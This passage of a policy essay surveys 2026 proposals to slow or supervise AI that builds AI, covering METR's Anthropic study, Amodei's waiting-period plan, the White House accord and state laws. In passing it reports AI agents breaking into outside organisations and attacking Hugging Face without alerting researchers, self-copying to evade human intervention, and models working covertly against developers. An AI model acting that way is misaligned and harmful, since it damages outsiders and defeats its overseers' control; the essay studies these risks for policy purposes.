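In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". The second reason is a real safety concern, but it applies to publication and not to showing a regulator the evidence in private. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, published by thezvi, suggests that Congress subpoena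 the full report.

David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind were sceptical of the study, according to the newsletter Hyperdimensional, whose author also works at OpenAI. Sceptics objected that the public version lacked empirical rigour and that Anthropic's rapidly growing spending on computing power seemed to drive its progress. METR had ruled out only the computing power used for training as the cause, but Anthropic also uses enormous amounts to run the models that write its code and analyse its experiments.

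This objection shows that the threshold is unclear. Suppose Anthropic buys twice as many chips, runs twice as many copies of Claude as research assistants and makes faster progress. AI did the extra work, but the company got it by buying more chips. This could count as AI automating research or as an increase in "compute or other inputs", and whether the second condition is met depends on which it is.

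Hyperdimensional also distinguishes weak from strong recursion. In weak recursion, people use a technology to make a better version of it, as smiths used iron tools to make more iron. In strong recursion, the technology plans and builds its successor by itself. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and people at Anthropic probably specified most of them, so the study is evidence of weak recursion. This is a fair reading, and METR also heard that AI was mostly assisting researchers. But Anthropic's threshold is about speed, so it can be crossed while people are still in charge. A faster pace already leaves staff less time to check each model before they use it to help build the next one.

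### A delay that outsiders could not check

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the second of his essays on slowing AI development to announce another pause. The company would delay the start of training for its next base model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable, though safety research would be exempt.

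This was closer to the 2023 promise than anything else Anthropic did that year, because no particular breach had forced it and rivals did not have to join in. In the essay, Amodei argued that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission (quoted by thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that outsiders can't check how long Anthropic's delay was or whether it achieved anything. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see the training start, and Anthropic alone would decide when its safeguards were ready. The article accepts that a delay probably did happen, because Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its October S-1, and lying about it there would have been risky.

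The 14-day rule is easier to state precisely, and it would limit Anthropic's capabilities research. METR's three unreleased models finished training about five or six weeks apart. At that pace, capabilities researchers would be without the newest model roughly a third of the time. They could still use the previous model, so they would lose only the newer model's improvements over it.

The exemption for safety research is harder to police. Hyperdimensional points out that work on understanding a model's internal reasoning can make the model both safer and more capable. If an engineer used a new model on its third day to study why it makes mistakes in long programming tasks, Anthropic could call the project safety research, and the fix might also make the next model a better programmer.

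## The 2026 proposals to limit AI that builds AI

Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week delay in an essay that mostly argued for laws covering every frontier developer. Scientists, campaigners, governments and other companies also proposed limits in 2025 and 2026, many of them after AI agents broke into outside organisations in the summer of 2026. Only some of these proposals mention recursive self-improvement, and those differ on whether to slow, supervise or forbid it.

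### Two proposals from 2025

The 2024 Beijing statement ruled out unapproved self-improvement but did not explain what approval would have to involve. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) proposes four safeguards for companies whose AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development. These companies should:

- understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even when agents do much of that work
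- detect agents that badly misuse the company's computers, for example by starting unauthorised training runs
- quickly tell their home government about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from automated research
- protect critical software from theft by people or AI systems, if rapid autonomous improvement becomes possible

A company could follow all four and still let agents do nearly all its research. The first is probably the most demanding, because staff would have to keep up with work they no longer do themselves. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon had already published safety policies that covered risks such as autonomous AI improvement.

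The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. The call left the choice of red lines to governments, but its organisers gave examples, including the Beijing line on systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation.

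Governments had not reached such an agreement by early December 2026, and no meeting on the calendar was likely to produce one in time. The UN General Assembly had scheduled an informal session on AI for December 15, but its aim was to build political support for a global dialogue in May 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

### Amodei's first essay and the outside evaluators

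In July 2026 a letter by employees appeared under the title "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei's essay of September 12 was called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises its three steps:

1. AI companies accept outside evaluators who work inside the company.
2. Democratic governments and the industry regulate the pace of AI together.
3. The United States coordinates with China on safety without giving up its export controls.

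A company can take only the first step by itself. Anthropic committed to it, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", according to ANI, but the post did not commit xAI to anything.

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo planned to have six people work within OpenAI for four months to examine whether training had given models a reason to work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect such behavior. These questions are especially important if models help build their successors, because a model that writes training software could pass its faults on to them.

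However, thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI gives the evaluators what it thinks each assessment needs, whereas an employee may come across something that nobody thought to show an evaluator. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so.

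### What leaders and campaigners asked for

Campaigners wanted Congress to make this kind of access compulsory. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to the US Senate on September 16 to ask for binding government safety standards with independent audits. They also wanted more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". A model might start work on the next one months before its public release, so a check before internal deployment could catch a dangerous model in time.

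Five days later a group of national leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026). It had 22 signatories at its launch, from 20 countries and the European Commission, and remained open to others. Most were heads of state or government, among them the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, and a few were foreign ministers. They had three requests:

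- Companies should have transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The leaders did not mention AI that builds AI. Their third request could cover it if one of the thresholds measured how much AI speeds up research, but they named no thresholds. They asked only for a meeting when a model crosses a threshold. The United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, were not among the launch signatories.

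The civil society group AI Safety Connect and its partners issued a statement on recursive self-improvement on September 24. Four days later Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, responded to the national leaders on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2017 Asilomar meeting. He welcomed their proposal for an institution but wanted countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research had made it safe. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, had already urged this. Brakel also wanted governments to invest in hardware that could verify compliance with a future agreement between the United States and China.

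An immediate limit has the advantage that it can apply before anyone detects a dangerous ability, but someone still has to define what it covers. If recursive self-improvement includes any use of AI to write training software, every leading company would have to change how its engineers work. If it means only a fully automatic loop, the limit might not yet apply to anyone. Brakel's condition for lifting the limit is also unsettled, because researchers do not agree on what evidence would show that self-improvement is safe.

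### The White House accord

On September 29 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to strengthen internal controls, hire external auditors and give a board committee responsibility for oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it was voluntary and legally unenforceable.

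The companies added deadlines at a meeting with administration officials on December 3. The Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes the White House statement in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). By the end of December, each company was to hire an auditor, and the companies were to announce a timetable for technical controls that monitor whether their models behave as intended. By January 31, 2027, they were to have minimum standards for internal controls.

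These dates make it easier to check whether companies are following the accord, for example by seeing whether each has an auditor in January. The technical controls are meant partly to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", a sensible response to the summer's break-ins. But the commitments in the White House statement do not limit how much of its research a company can hand over to AI, and each company chooses its own auditor.

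In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation released a proposal that dealt more directly with AI that builds AI. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported that the framework would give the federal government more insight into AI's role in developing new models. Disclosure alone would not slow development, but it would help with the problem METR found at Anthropic, where the company's public report understated how much its research had accelerated.

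### A waiting period before a model builds its successor

Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, was more specific than his first. He set out five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier developers. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI describe them:

- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the risks when it starts to train a new frontier model and when it starts to use the model internally, as well as before release. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
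- **Tests and audits.** Government agencies or licensed third parties would test for dangers such as loss of control. Regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would have access similar to an employee's, under an arrangement modelled on bank supervision.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company could not use a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
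- **Safety standards that rise with capability.** An agency could block training or deployment if a model passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Amodei preferred this to a cap on computing power, but proposed no values for the thresholds.

The speed limit is the most original of these. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor without people, and he distinguishes this from ordinary AI assistance. But during the wait, his rule would stop both. This makes the rule easier to inspect, because the company's access records could show whether capabilities researchers had used the new model, and an inspector would not have to decide whether people were really in charge.

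The effect of the wait depends on how often a company finishes a new model. METR's three unreleased Anthropic models were finished about 40 days apart. At that pace, if each model improved enough to trigger the rule, a 60-day wait would keep the newest one or two models out of capabilities research at any time, and a 90-day wait would keep out the newest two or three.

In the growth model dA/dt = cA^p, a wait of this kind makes the rate of progress depend on earlier ability. If researchers can use only models that are at least w days old, the equation becomes dA/dt = cA(t − w)^p. Ability then cannot reach infinity in a finite time, even if p is 2, because progress over the next w days depends only on models that already exist. Growth can still speed up from one period to the next, so the wait prevents the most extreme kind of explosion but does not keep AI at a safe level. The wait also gives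 people time to study each model before it affects the next.

The rule has a gap, though, because it applies only to a *much* more capable model. If each model were compared only with the one before it, a company could release a series of small improvements to its own researchers without triggering a wait. Comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait would close the gap. A legislature would still have to choose a measure of capability, and METR's confidence interval for Anthropic's acceleration shows how imprecise such measures can be.

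A law would also remove much of the competitive disadvantage of waiting, since every American company would have to wait. In The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Foreign companies could still catch up, and Amodei supported three bills to tighten export restrictions on technology such as AI chips.

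Others in the debate wanted to limit how capable AI becomes as well as how fast it develops. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argued that people might be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding, even if its builders had aligned it perfectly. Representative Greg Casar, who had joined Senator Bernie Sanders in proposing a ban on superintelligence, called for the ban again the same day, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. Amodei still considered a full pause infeasible and undesirable. He feared that authoritarian states would build AI first, and he believed that companies could build it safely.

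The blogger thezvi supported much of the plan but doubted that the risk assessments would constrain an unwilling company. It is hard to specify a report that a company could not fill with reassuring text. Independent auditors would help only if the law set a standard for them to audit against and a consequence for companies that failed it. Amodei's second principle would let regulators block a model that failed, but it leaves the standard to be set later.

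### Britain's planned standards

That day, the directors of the UK AI Security Institute also warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), dated November 29, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they said they were highly uncertain about this. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

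The directors were worried about partial as well as full automation. According to Inc. Russia (2026), the letter gives figures from OpenAI, where the average researcher was directing agents that did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. A researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day checking 48 hours of agents' work would have ten minutes for each hour of it. If people can't keep up, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and the mistakes those systems miss could affect the next generation of models.

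Much of this evidence comes from the companies' own estimates. The directors also listed reasons why progress might slow, including shortages of chips and training data and the models' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. Their concern about checking applies whenever agents produce more work than staff can review, even without an intelligence explosion.

The AI Security Institute planned to publish, within weeks, draft voluntary standards on monitoring frontier models, transparency about automated research, and risk management. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it had said that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and hoped to develop best practice with the industry. Such practices could later become formal technical standards, but until then companies could decline to follow them.

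10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out Burnham's plan for a wider agreement, a "Manchester Compact", during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It would be based on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. Developers would report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check how they manage risks. Unlike the September call, a G20 agreement would need the support of both the United States and China. The leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act.

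| Proposal | What would trigger it | Enforcer | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | A system crosses a red line that governments have still to choose | Governments | None without an agreement |
| National leaders' call | Deployment triggers testing, and an unspecified threshold triggers a meeting of states | Possibly a new international institution | None |
| Türk and Brakel | Nothing, since limits would start immediately | Governments, through pressure on companies | None |
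| White House accord | Deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027 | The companies and auditors they hire | None |
| Amodei's principles | The start of training or internal use, a large gain in capability, or a threshold without adequate safeguards | Regulators who could block a model | Binding if Congress passed them |
| UK institute's standards | Not yet published | None | Voluntary |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | A system can match human performance across a broad range of tasks | A new federal agency | Binding if Congress passed it, with prison terms |

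### Separating routine assistance from self-improvement

An AI model that corrects an engineer's spelling in training software has helped to build AI, but few people would want a regulator to investigate. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson considers how to distinguish routine AI-assisted development from true recursive self-improvement. Jackson directs AI security research at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. Her article is the first in a series on the subject, and one of its questions is which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

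A configuration is the way a company sets a model up, including what the model may do and who checks it. Its importance is easiest to see when the model stays the same. Suppose a laboratory uses one model in three ways:

- An engineer asks it for a short piece of code, reads the code and decides whether to use it.
- It runs 50 experiments overnight that a researcher has planned, and the researcher studies the results in the morning.
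- It chooses the experiments, rewrites the training software, starts a training run and judges whether the new model is better.

A capability threshold treats these cases alike, because the model has the same abilities in each. A rule about configurations could place no limits on the engineer, require records of the overnight experiments, and forbid the automatic loop unless a person approved each training run. An inspector could check some of this by looking at which accounts have permission to start a large run, without measuring intelligence.

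The figures from OpenAI show why the middle case is difficult. A researcher who plans 50 experiments and reads every result is still directing the work. But if agents run 5,000 and summarise them, the researcher may approve conclusions that nobody has checked, even though the permissions have not changed. A good rule would therefore also need to cover how much work people review. It would probably need a capability threshold too, because a weak model in an automatic loop may achieve nothing, while a very capable one could do harm in one night.

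### What the law already reaches before release

The EU AI Act's exemption for research does not cover testing in real-world conditions (Article 2(8)), so a company cannot claim the exemption when it tries out a system on the public. That limit would probably not apply to an agent that escapes from a simulated test, because the company never meant to test it in the real world.

The Act also requires early notification of the largest general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition, or of learning that the model will meet it. A company planning a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations knows before it starts that it will pass the threshold, a fifth of the way through, so the Commission can learn about the model before its release. But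 the Commission's strongest powers are to restrict a model's sale or withdraw it from the market, which would not stop a company from using the model to build another one.

California's SB 53 goes further by covering developers' internal use of their models. Large frontier developers must publish how they manage the catastrophic risks of this use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their internal-use assessments, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. The law defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Doubling the speed of research is therefore not in itself a catastrophic risk, though a company might have to consider its consequences.

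SB 53 does not let the state approve or stop training. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. thezvi takes this as a sign that companies will submit one document to regulators and use another to make decisions. Having two documents is not necessarily evidence of bad faith, since a legal filing has to follow the statute's terms. But a company that can be penalized for breaking its published framework has a reason to promise less in it.

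New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq. The final version is close to California's law and also relies mainly on published safety frameworks and incident reports. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, but that period starts only once they determine that one has occurred. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the co-founder of a security company, says that a false tip from one of Anthropic's models to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days.

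Federal rules on this stage of development are mostly advisory. In October, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, published guidance on how developers should prevent and respond to incidents during training and evaluation. Biometric Update cites a comparison by Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University, who classifies the federal process under Executive Order 14409 as voluntary and the duties in California and the EU as binding.

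But the US government can act quickly once a model is in use. In June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that someone had bypassed a safeguard. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone for 18 days.

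## The argument for making rules before the danger appears

The biologists of 1974, the nanotechnologists of 1999 and the campaigners of 2026 all wanted rules in place before a disaster happened. Their case for preemptive norms has five premises:

1. People may be unable to recall a system that copies or improves itself.
2. The warning time may be shorter than the time it takes to agree on a rule.
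3. A rule is easier to adopt before money and careers depend on breaking it.
4. The harm can begin during research, so rules on products come too late.
5. Holding back costs less than the loss it guards against.

The first two matter most for the timing. If people could always recall a dangerous system, or had years of clear warning, they could wait and write a better rule later.

### Recalling a system that spreads or improves

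In 2024, 25 experts on AI and its governance warned in *Science* that AI systems might copy their algorithms across global server networks to avoid human intervention, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*. To get rid of the copies, people would have to find them quickly enough. Let R be the average number of new copies that each copy makes before somebody removes it. The number of copies grows if R is above 1, and they die out if R is below 1. If each copy makes one new copy a day, R is 0.5 when defenders remove copies after half a day on average, but 10 when copies survive for ten days.

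Premise 1 is too strong for a model that runs only on expensive servers, because the owners would probably notice. It is more plausible for a model small enough to run on a home computer, since many home computers are unmonitored.

A self-improving system is easier to stop while it stays in its developer's data centre, because staff can cut the power and delete the weights. Deleting them would achieve little if someone had already stolen the weights or the training recipe. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the recipe and perhaps the weights.

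Staff also have to know when to stop. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, gives the example of a judge deciding bail after an AI system has labelled the defendant "high-risk". The judge may rarely go against the label, even though judges know bail cases well. Researchers would find it harder still to overrule a superhuman AI's assessment that its even more capable successor was safe. People could lose control this way even if they were still able to switch the system off.

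### Whether the warning would come in time

The NIH guidelines came 23 months after the biologists' letter of July 1974. One way to see how much AI might change in that time is to look at the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them.

METR (2026) reports that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. More recent estimates are faster. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened theirs from 5.5 months to 4 months (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 months (Lifland). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also gives four months. If the length doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(23/d) in 23 months:

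| Doubling time | Doublings in 23 months | Growth | A one-hour task becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 | 10-fold | 10 hours |
| 4.5 months | 5.1 | 35-fold | 35 hours |
| 4 months | 5.8 | 54-fold | 54 hours |

If the faster estimates are right, a committee that worked as quickly as the biologists did would find that models had changed greatly by the time it finished its rules.

However, task length does not measure danger. An agent that spends 54 hours writing accounting software may be harmless, while Palisade's agents spread to three more machines in under three hours. The trend also depends on which tasks the evaluators choose. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that call for judgement, such as designing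 a new evaluation. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. By his reading of company data, models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. If task length doubled every four months, models would close a 33-fold gap in about 20 months, so the gap alone would be only modestly reassuring. Naam's more important finding is that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

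Lifland and colleagues expect much less time. In November they forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean an AI that a company would rather rely on alone for its research than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. If governments began drafting rules in December 2026 and took as long as the biologists, they would finish in November 2028. But less than three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of the group's model, the acceleration that METR then estimated at Anthropic had under a 4 percent chance. Forecasts that move so far can also move back. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even people who fear an AI takeover mostly expect the extreme risks in a few years, not a few months.

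The warning might also come after the event. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, 16 weeks after July 15.

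Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, offers a theoretical reason to expect late warnings. He defines a number for self-improvement that works much like R does for copies:

R_AI = χa/σ

Here a is how strongly a gain in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing and training and reaches the next model, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R_AI is above 1, small gains lead to larger ones. Suppose a = 2, σ = 1 and χ = 0.4. Then R_AI is 0.8, and the effect of each gain fades. If the company streamlines its reviews so that χ rises to 0.6, R_AI becomes 1.2, although the model is no cleverer than before. The acceleration might at first be too slight to notice, and a test of the model's abilities would not detect the change in R_AI.

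These numbers are only illustrations, and existing evaluations don't measure the feedback directly. Burtsev also finds that fast progress can occur with R_AI below 1, so a steep benchmark curve doesn't prove that self-amplification has begun.

Premise 2 is therefore plausible for self-improvement but far from certain. The biologists also had a way to deal with it, a moratorium on the two riskiest types of experiment while they worked out the details. A stopgap like this needs much less than 23 months of warning, though people have to agree on it quickly.

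### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy in Britain, set out the problem behind premise 3 in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and jobs depend on it, and change has become slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. A strict rule based on that finding would have reduced dust but done nothing about exhaust fumes.

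Premise 3 uses only the half of the dilemma that favours acting early. That half fits the AI companies well, since Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause after the company's value had risen almost a hundredfold. But early rules face indifference as well as ignorance, and people with no reason to oppose a rule may have no reason to follow it either. The AAAI panel of 2009 could have proposed research guidelines without threatening anybody's salary, but it proposed none.

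Recursive self-improvement already has funding but is still poorly understood. In October 2026, Conitzer attended an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, where his working group tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with it. One person dropped out because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions, ranging from fixing weaknesses in computer security to deeply understanding how to align more advanced AI. Another condition was that the AI would not take over most of the universe by sending out space probes.

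Conitzer thinks the members disagreed because they were imagining different outcomes:

- AI much like today's, but far better at tasks such as hacking and proving theorems
- AI that acts in the physical world by itself, for example by running and building robot factories, but still reasons in ways people can follow
- AI whose ideas people could not understand even if it tried to explain them

Better computer security would help a lot with the first outcome but probably very little with the third. Conitzer knows of no good way to predict which would occur, and wants to understand that better before anyone proceeds.

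Collingridge himself advised choosing decisions that people can easily correct if they turn out to be wrong. The NIH guidelines worked this way, since the agency could relax them as evidence came in. Experts writing in *Science* proposed something similar for AI. According to the University of Oxford, strict requirements would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capability milestones and relax if progress slowed. Governments could agree on such a rule before they knew when it would apply.

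The blogger thezvi argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan is bad if it assumes the crucial events won't happen in 2027 or if it fails when they happen later. A plan with an automatic trigger can avoid both faults if someone measures progress reliably. Genewein and colleagues recommend tracking indicators of how far AI has automated AI research, which they call a relatively modest measure. This tracking would be worthwhile even if governments never agreed on a trigger.

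### Harm that starts in the laboratory

Premise 4 has the best evidence. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and according to National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself*, no agent alerted a researcher. A rule that applied only once a product was sold would not have covered the attack. The case shows that research can harm outsiders, but not that the harm can be irreversible, because these agents were not improving themselves and the attack ended within days.

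Another reason to start with research is that a self-improving model can pass its faults on to its successors before the public sees any of them. National Law Review reports one laboratory's warning that such faults could become more frequent and harder to understand with each generation. It suggests borrowing an old rule from finance, under which a firm that uses automated systems must say who supervises them. An AI company could name the person responsible for each training run without having to predict what the model will do.

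Rules on research apply to more harmless work than rules on products do, because most experiments never lead to a product. It is therefore important that following the research rules takes little time or money.

### What restraint costs

Let C be the cost of a rule, L the loss it guards against, and q the amount by which the rule lowers the probability of that loss. The rule is worth having if qL is greater than C. If the rule costs $20 billion and the loss would be $5 trillion, the rule has to lower the probability by more than 0.4 percentage points.

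The relevant quantity, q, is the reduction in risk, not the total risk. If one company stops and its rivals carry on, q may be close to zero even when the danger is great. It could be negative if the company that stops was the most careful one.

If L is the end of humanity, qL exceeds almost any cost, however small q is. Arguments that rest on the size of the loss can therefore support opposite policies, because one person can claim that a pause lowers the risk slightly and another that it raises the risk slightly. A very large L makes it more important to have evidence about q.

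Whether Premise 5 is true therefore depends on the rule. A rule against unapproved copying would have few downsides, because companies could approve the ordinary copies they run on their own servers. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause in frontier development or a substantial slowdown, followed by an international agreement. That would have much greater downsides, since it would also delay medical and scientific advances. They consider it urgent because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. Anyone who agrees with both their forecast and that judgement has a strong case for accepting the downsides, while someone persuaded by Naam's data will probably prefer a less disruptive rule.

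### Objections to early rules

Critics often object that early rules are vague or target the wrong thing. Early rules can be precise, as the 1974 letter was, but it is harder to ensure they target the right thing, as the royal commission found with dust. An expiry date limits the damage because lawmakers then have to justify the rule again with newer evidence.

Early rules could also block useful research, including research on safety. Every frontier company uses AI to help monitor its agents and protect its systems, and a ban on AI in AI development would stop that. An exemption for safety work solves part of the problem, but it can be too broad. Some people in the field hope to automate alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people want. Conitzer points out that if people fully automate this research, building the automated researcher is the last alignment work they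 do. They would have to get that step right before knowing what problems would follow. An exemption should therefore cover AI that helps safety researchers, but not AI that does the research without them.

Another objection is that rules favour established companies. A $5 million audit would cost 0.05 percent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion, but half for one with revenue of $10 million. California's SB 53 and Amodei's proposals largely avoid this problem by applying their main duties only to the largest developers. But smaller companies may also do dangerous work. Conitzer names several start-ups working on self-improving AI, including Recursive and Ricursive Intelligence. A rule based on revenue might miss them, so it would be better to base rules on how much computing power a company uses and what its agents may do without approval.

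Verification is a more serious problem. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat. Mother Jones notes that outside groups get access at the companies' discretion and are far less independent than bank examiners are expected to be. A law could require access, though some things would stay hidden. Inspectors can find a large data centre and read its access logs, but they can't easily tell whether an engineer understood the code she approved, or what someone does at home with a downloaded model. It makes sense to base rules on what inspectors can see, as long as it is closely connected to the danger.

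The last common objection is that speculation about runaway AI draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming. *Mother Jones* observes that a small circle of non-profits, mainly worried about existential risks, has nearly monopolised the term "AI safety". A legislature has limited time, and a ban on self-improvement doesn't help someone who was refused a loan because of a faulty model. But the experts in *Science* estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concerned safety, so this research can't have displaced much other work. Many early measures also help with present harms, which is a reason to pass those measures first. For example, if companies have to report incidents and protect staff who raise concerns, they may reveal a biased lending model as well as an escaped agent.

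### What counts as recursive self-improvement

In the dispute over METR's study, Dean Ball distinguished weak recursion, in which people use a technology to improve it, from strong recursion, in which the technology develops its successor by itself. He thinks strong recursion has never happened, even among people, since they don't design better brains for their children.

Ball supports laws and norms that keep people in practical control of AI development, and thinks handing that control to AI would be a bad idea. But he opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI. He regards weak recursion as normal technological progress and expects it to bring better medicines, new materials and safer software. He accepts that it could also make AI advance faster than ever and raise the risks, so he supports embedded evaluators, audits and incident reports.

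AI assistance doesn't necessarily start a runaway process, though some campaigners treat it as if it does. However, weak recursion can still reduce the time people have to react. Cotra estimates what it would take for AI to double a company's overall rate of progress. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If computing power matters about as much as the researchers' own work, that work has to speed up by the square of this, or roughly four to nine times. These are rough estimates, but a safety team that worked only twice as fast as before would fall well behind.

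Weak recursion can also turn into strong recursion without a clear break. Conitzer's group asked whether it would still count as recursive self-improvement if people only supplied hardware or approved each step. If people approved steps they no longer understood, the process would in practice be strong recursion, even if it still formally counted as weak. Ball insists on control that is real and not just nominal, so he would presumably object to this too, but an inspector would struggle to tell when it began.

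Salvaggio doubts that AI can improve itself in a closed loop, and he also asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. People choose the tasks, write the tests and set the goals, so they help determine what counts as better. Running many agents without people doesn't necessarily help, because the agents are copies with the same training and tend to converge on the same ideas. He compares the result to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker until the sound grows into noise.

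In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley of University College London says it is "nonsense" that AI will start generating better and better AI by itself. He says a system would also have to improve its own hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world.

Both criticisms suggest that a fully closed loop is further away, but an AI company already has people who choose the goals and buy the hardware. Burtsev therefore treats self-improvement as a property of the whole research operation, including its staff. In his model, that operation can become self-amplifying while people still do some of the work. If he is right, Salvaggio's doubt is a good reason not to write rules about systems "designed to recursively self-improve", as the Asilomar principle does. A rule could instead cover how a company develops its models, so that no one has to decide which part of the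 company counts as the "self" in self-improvement.

### Which premises hold

The argument gives different results for self-replication and recursive self-improvement.

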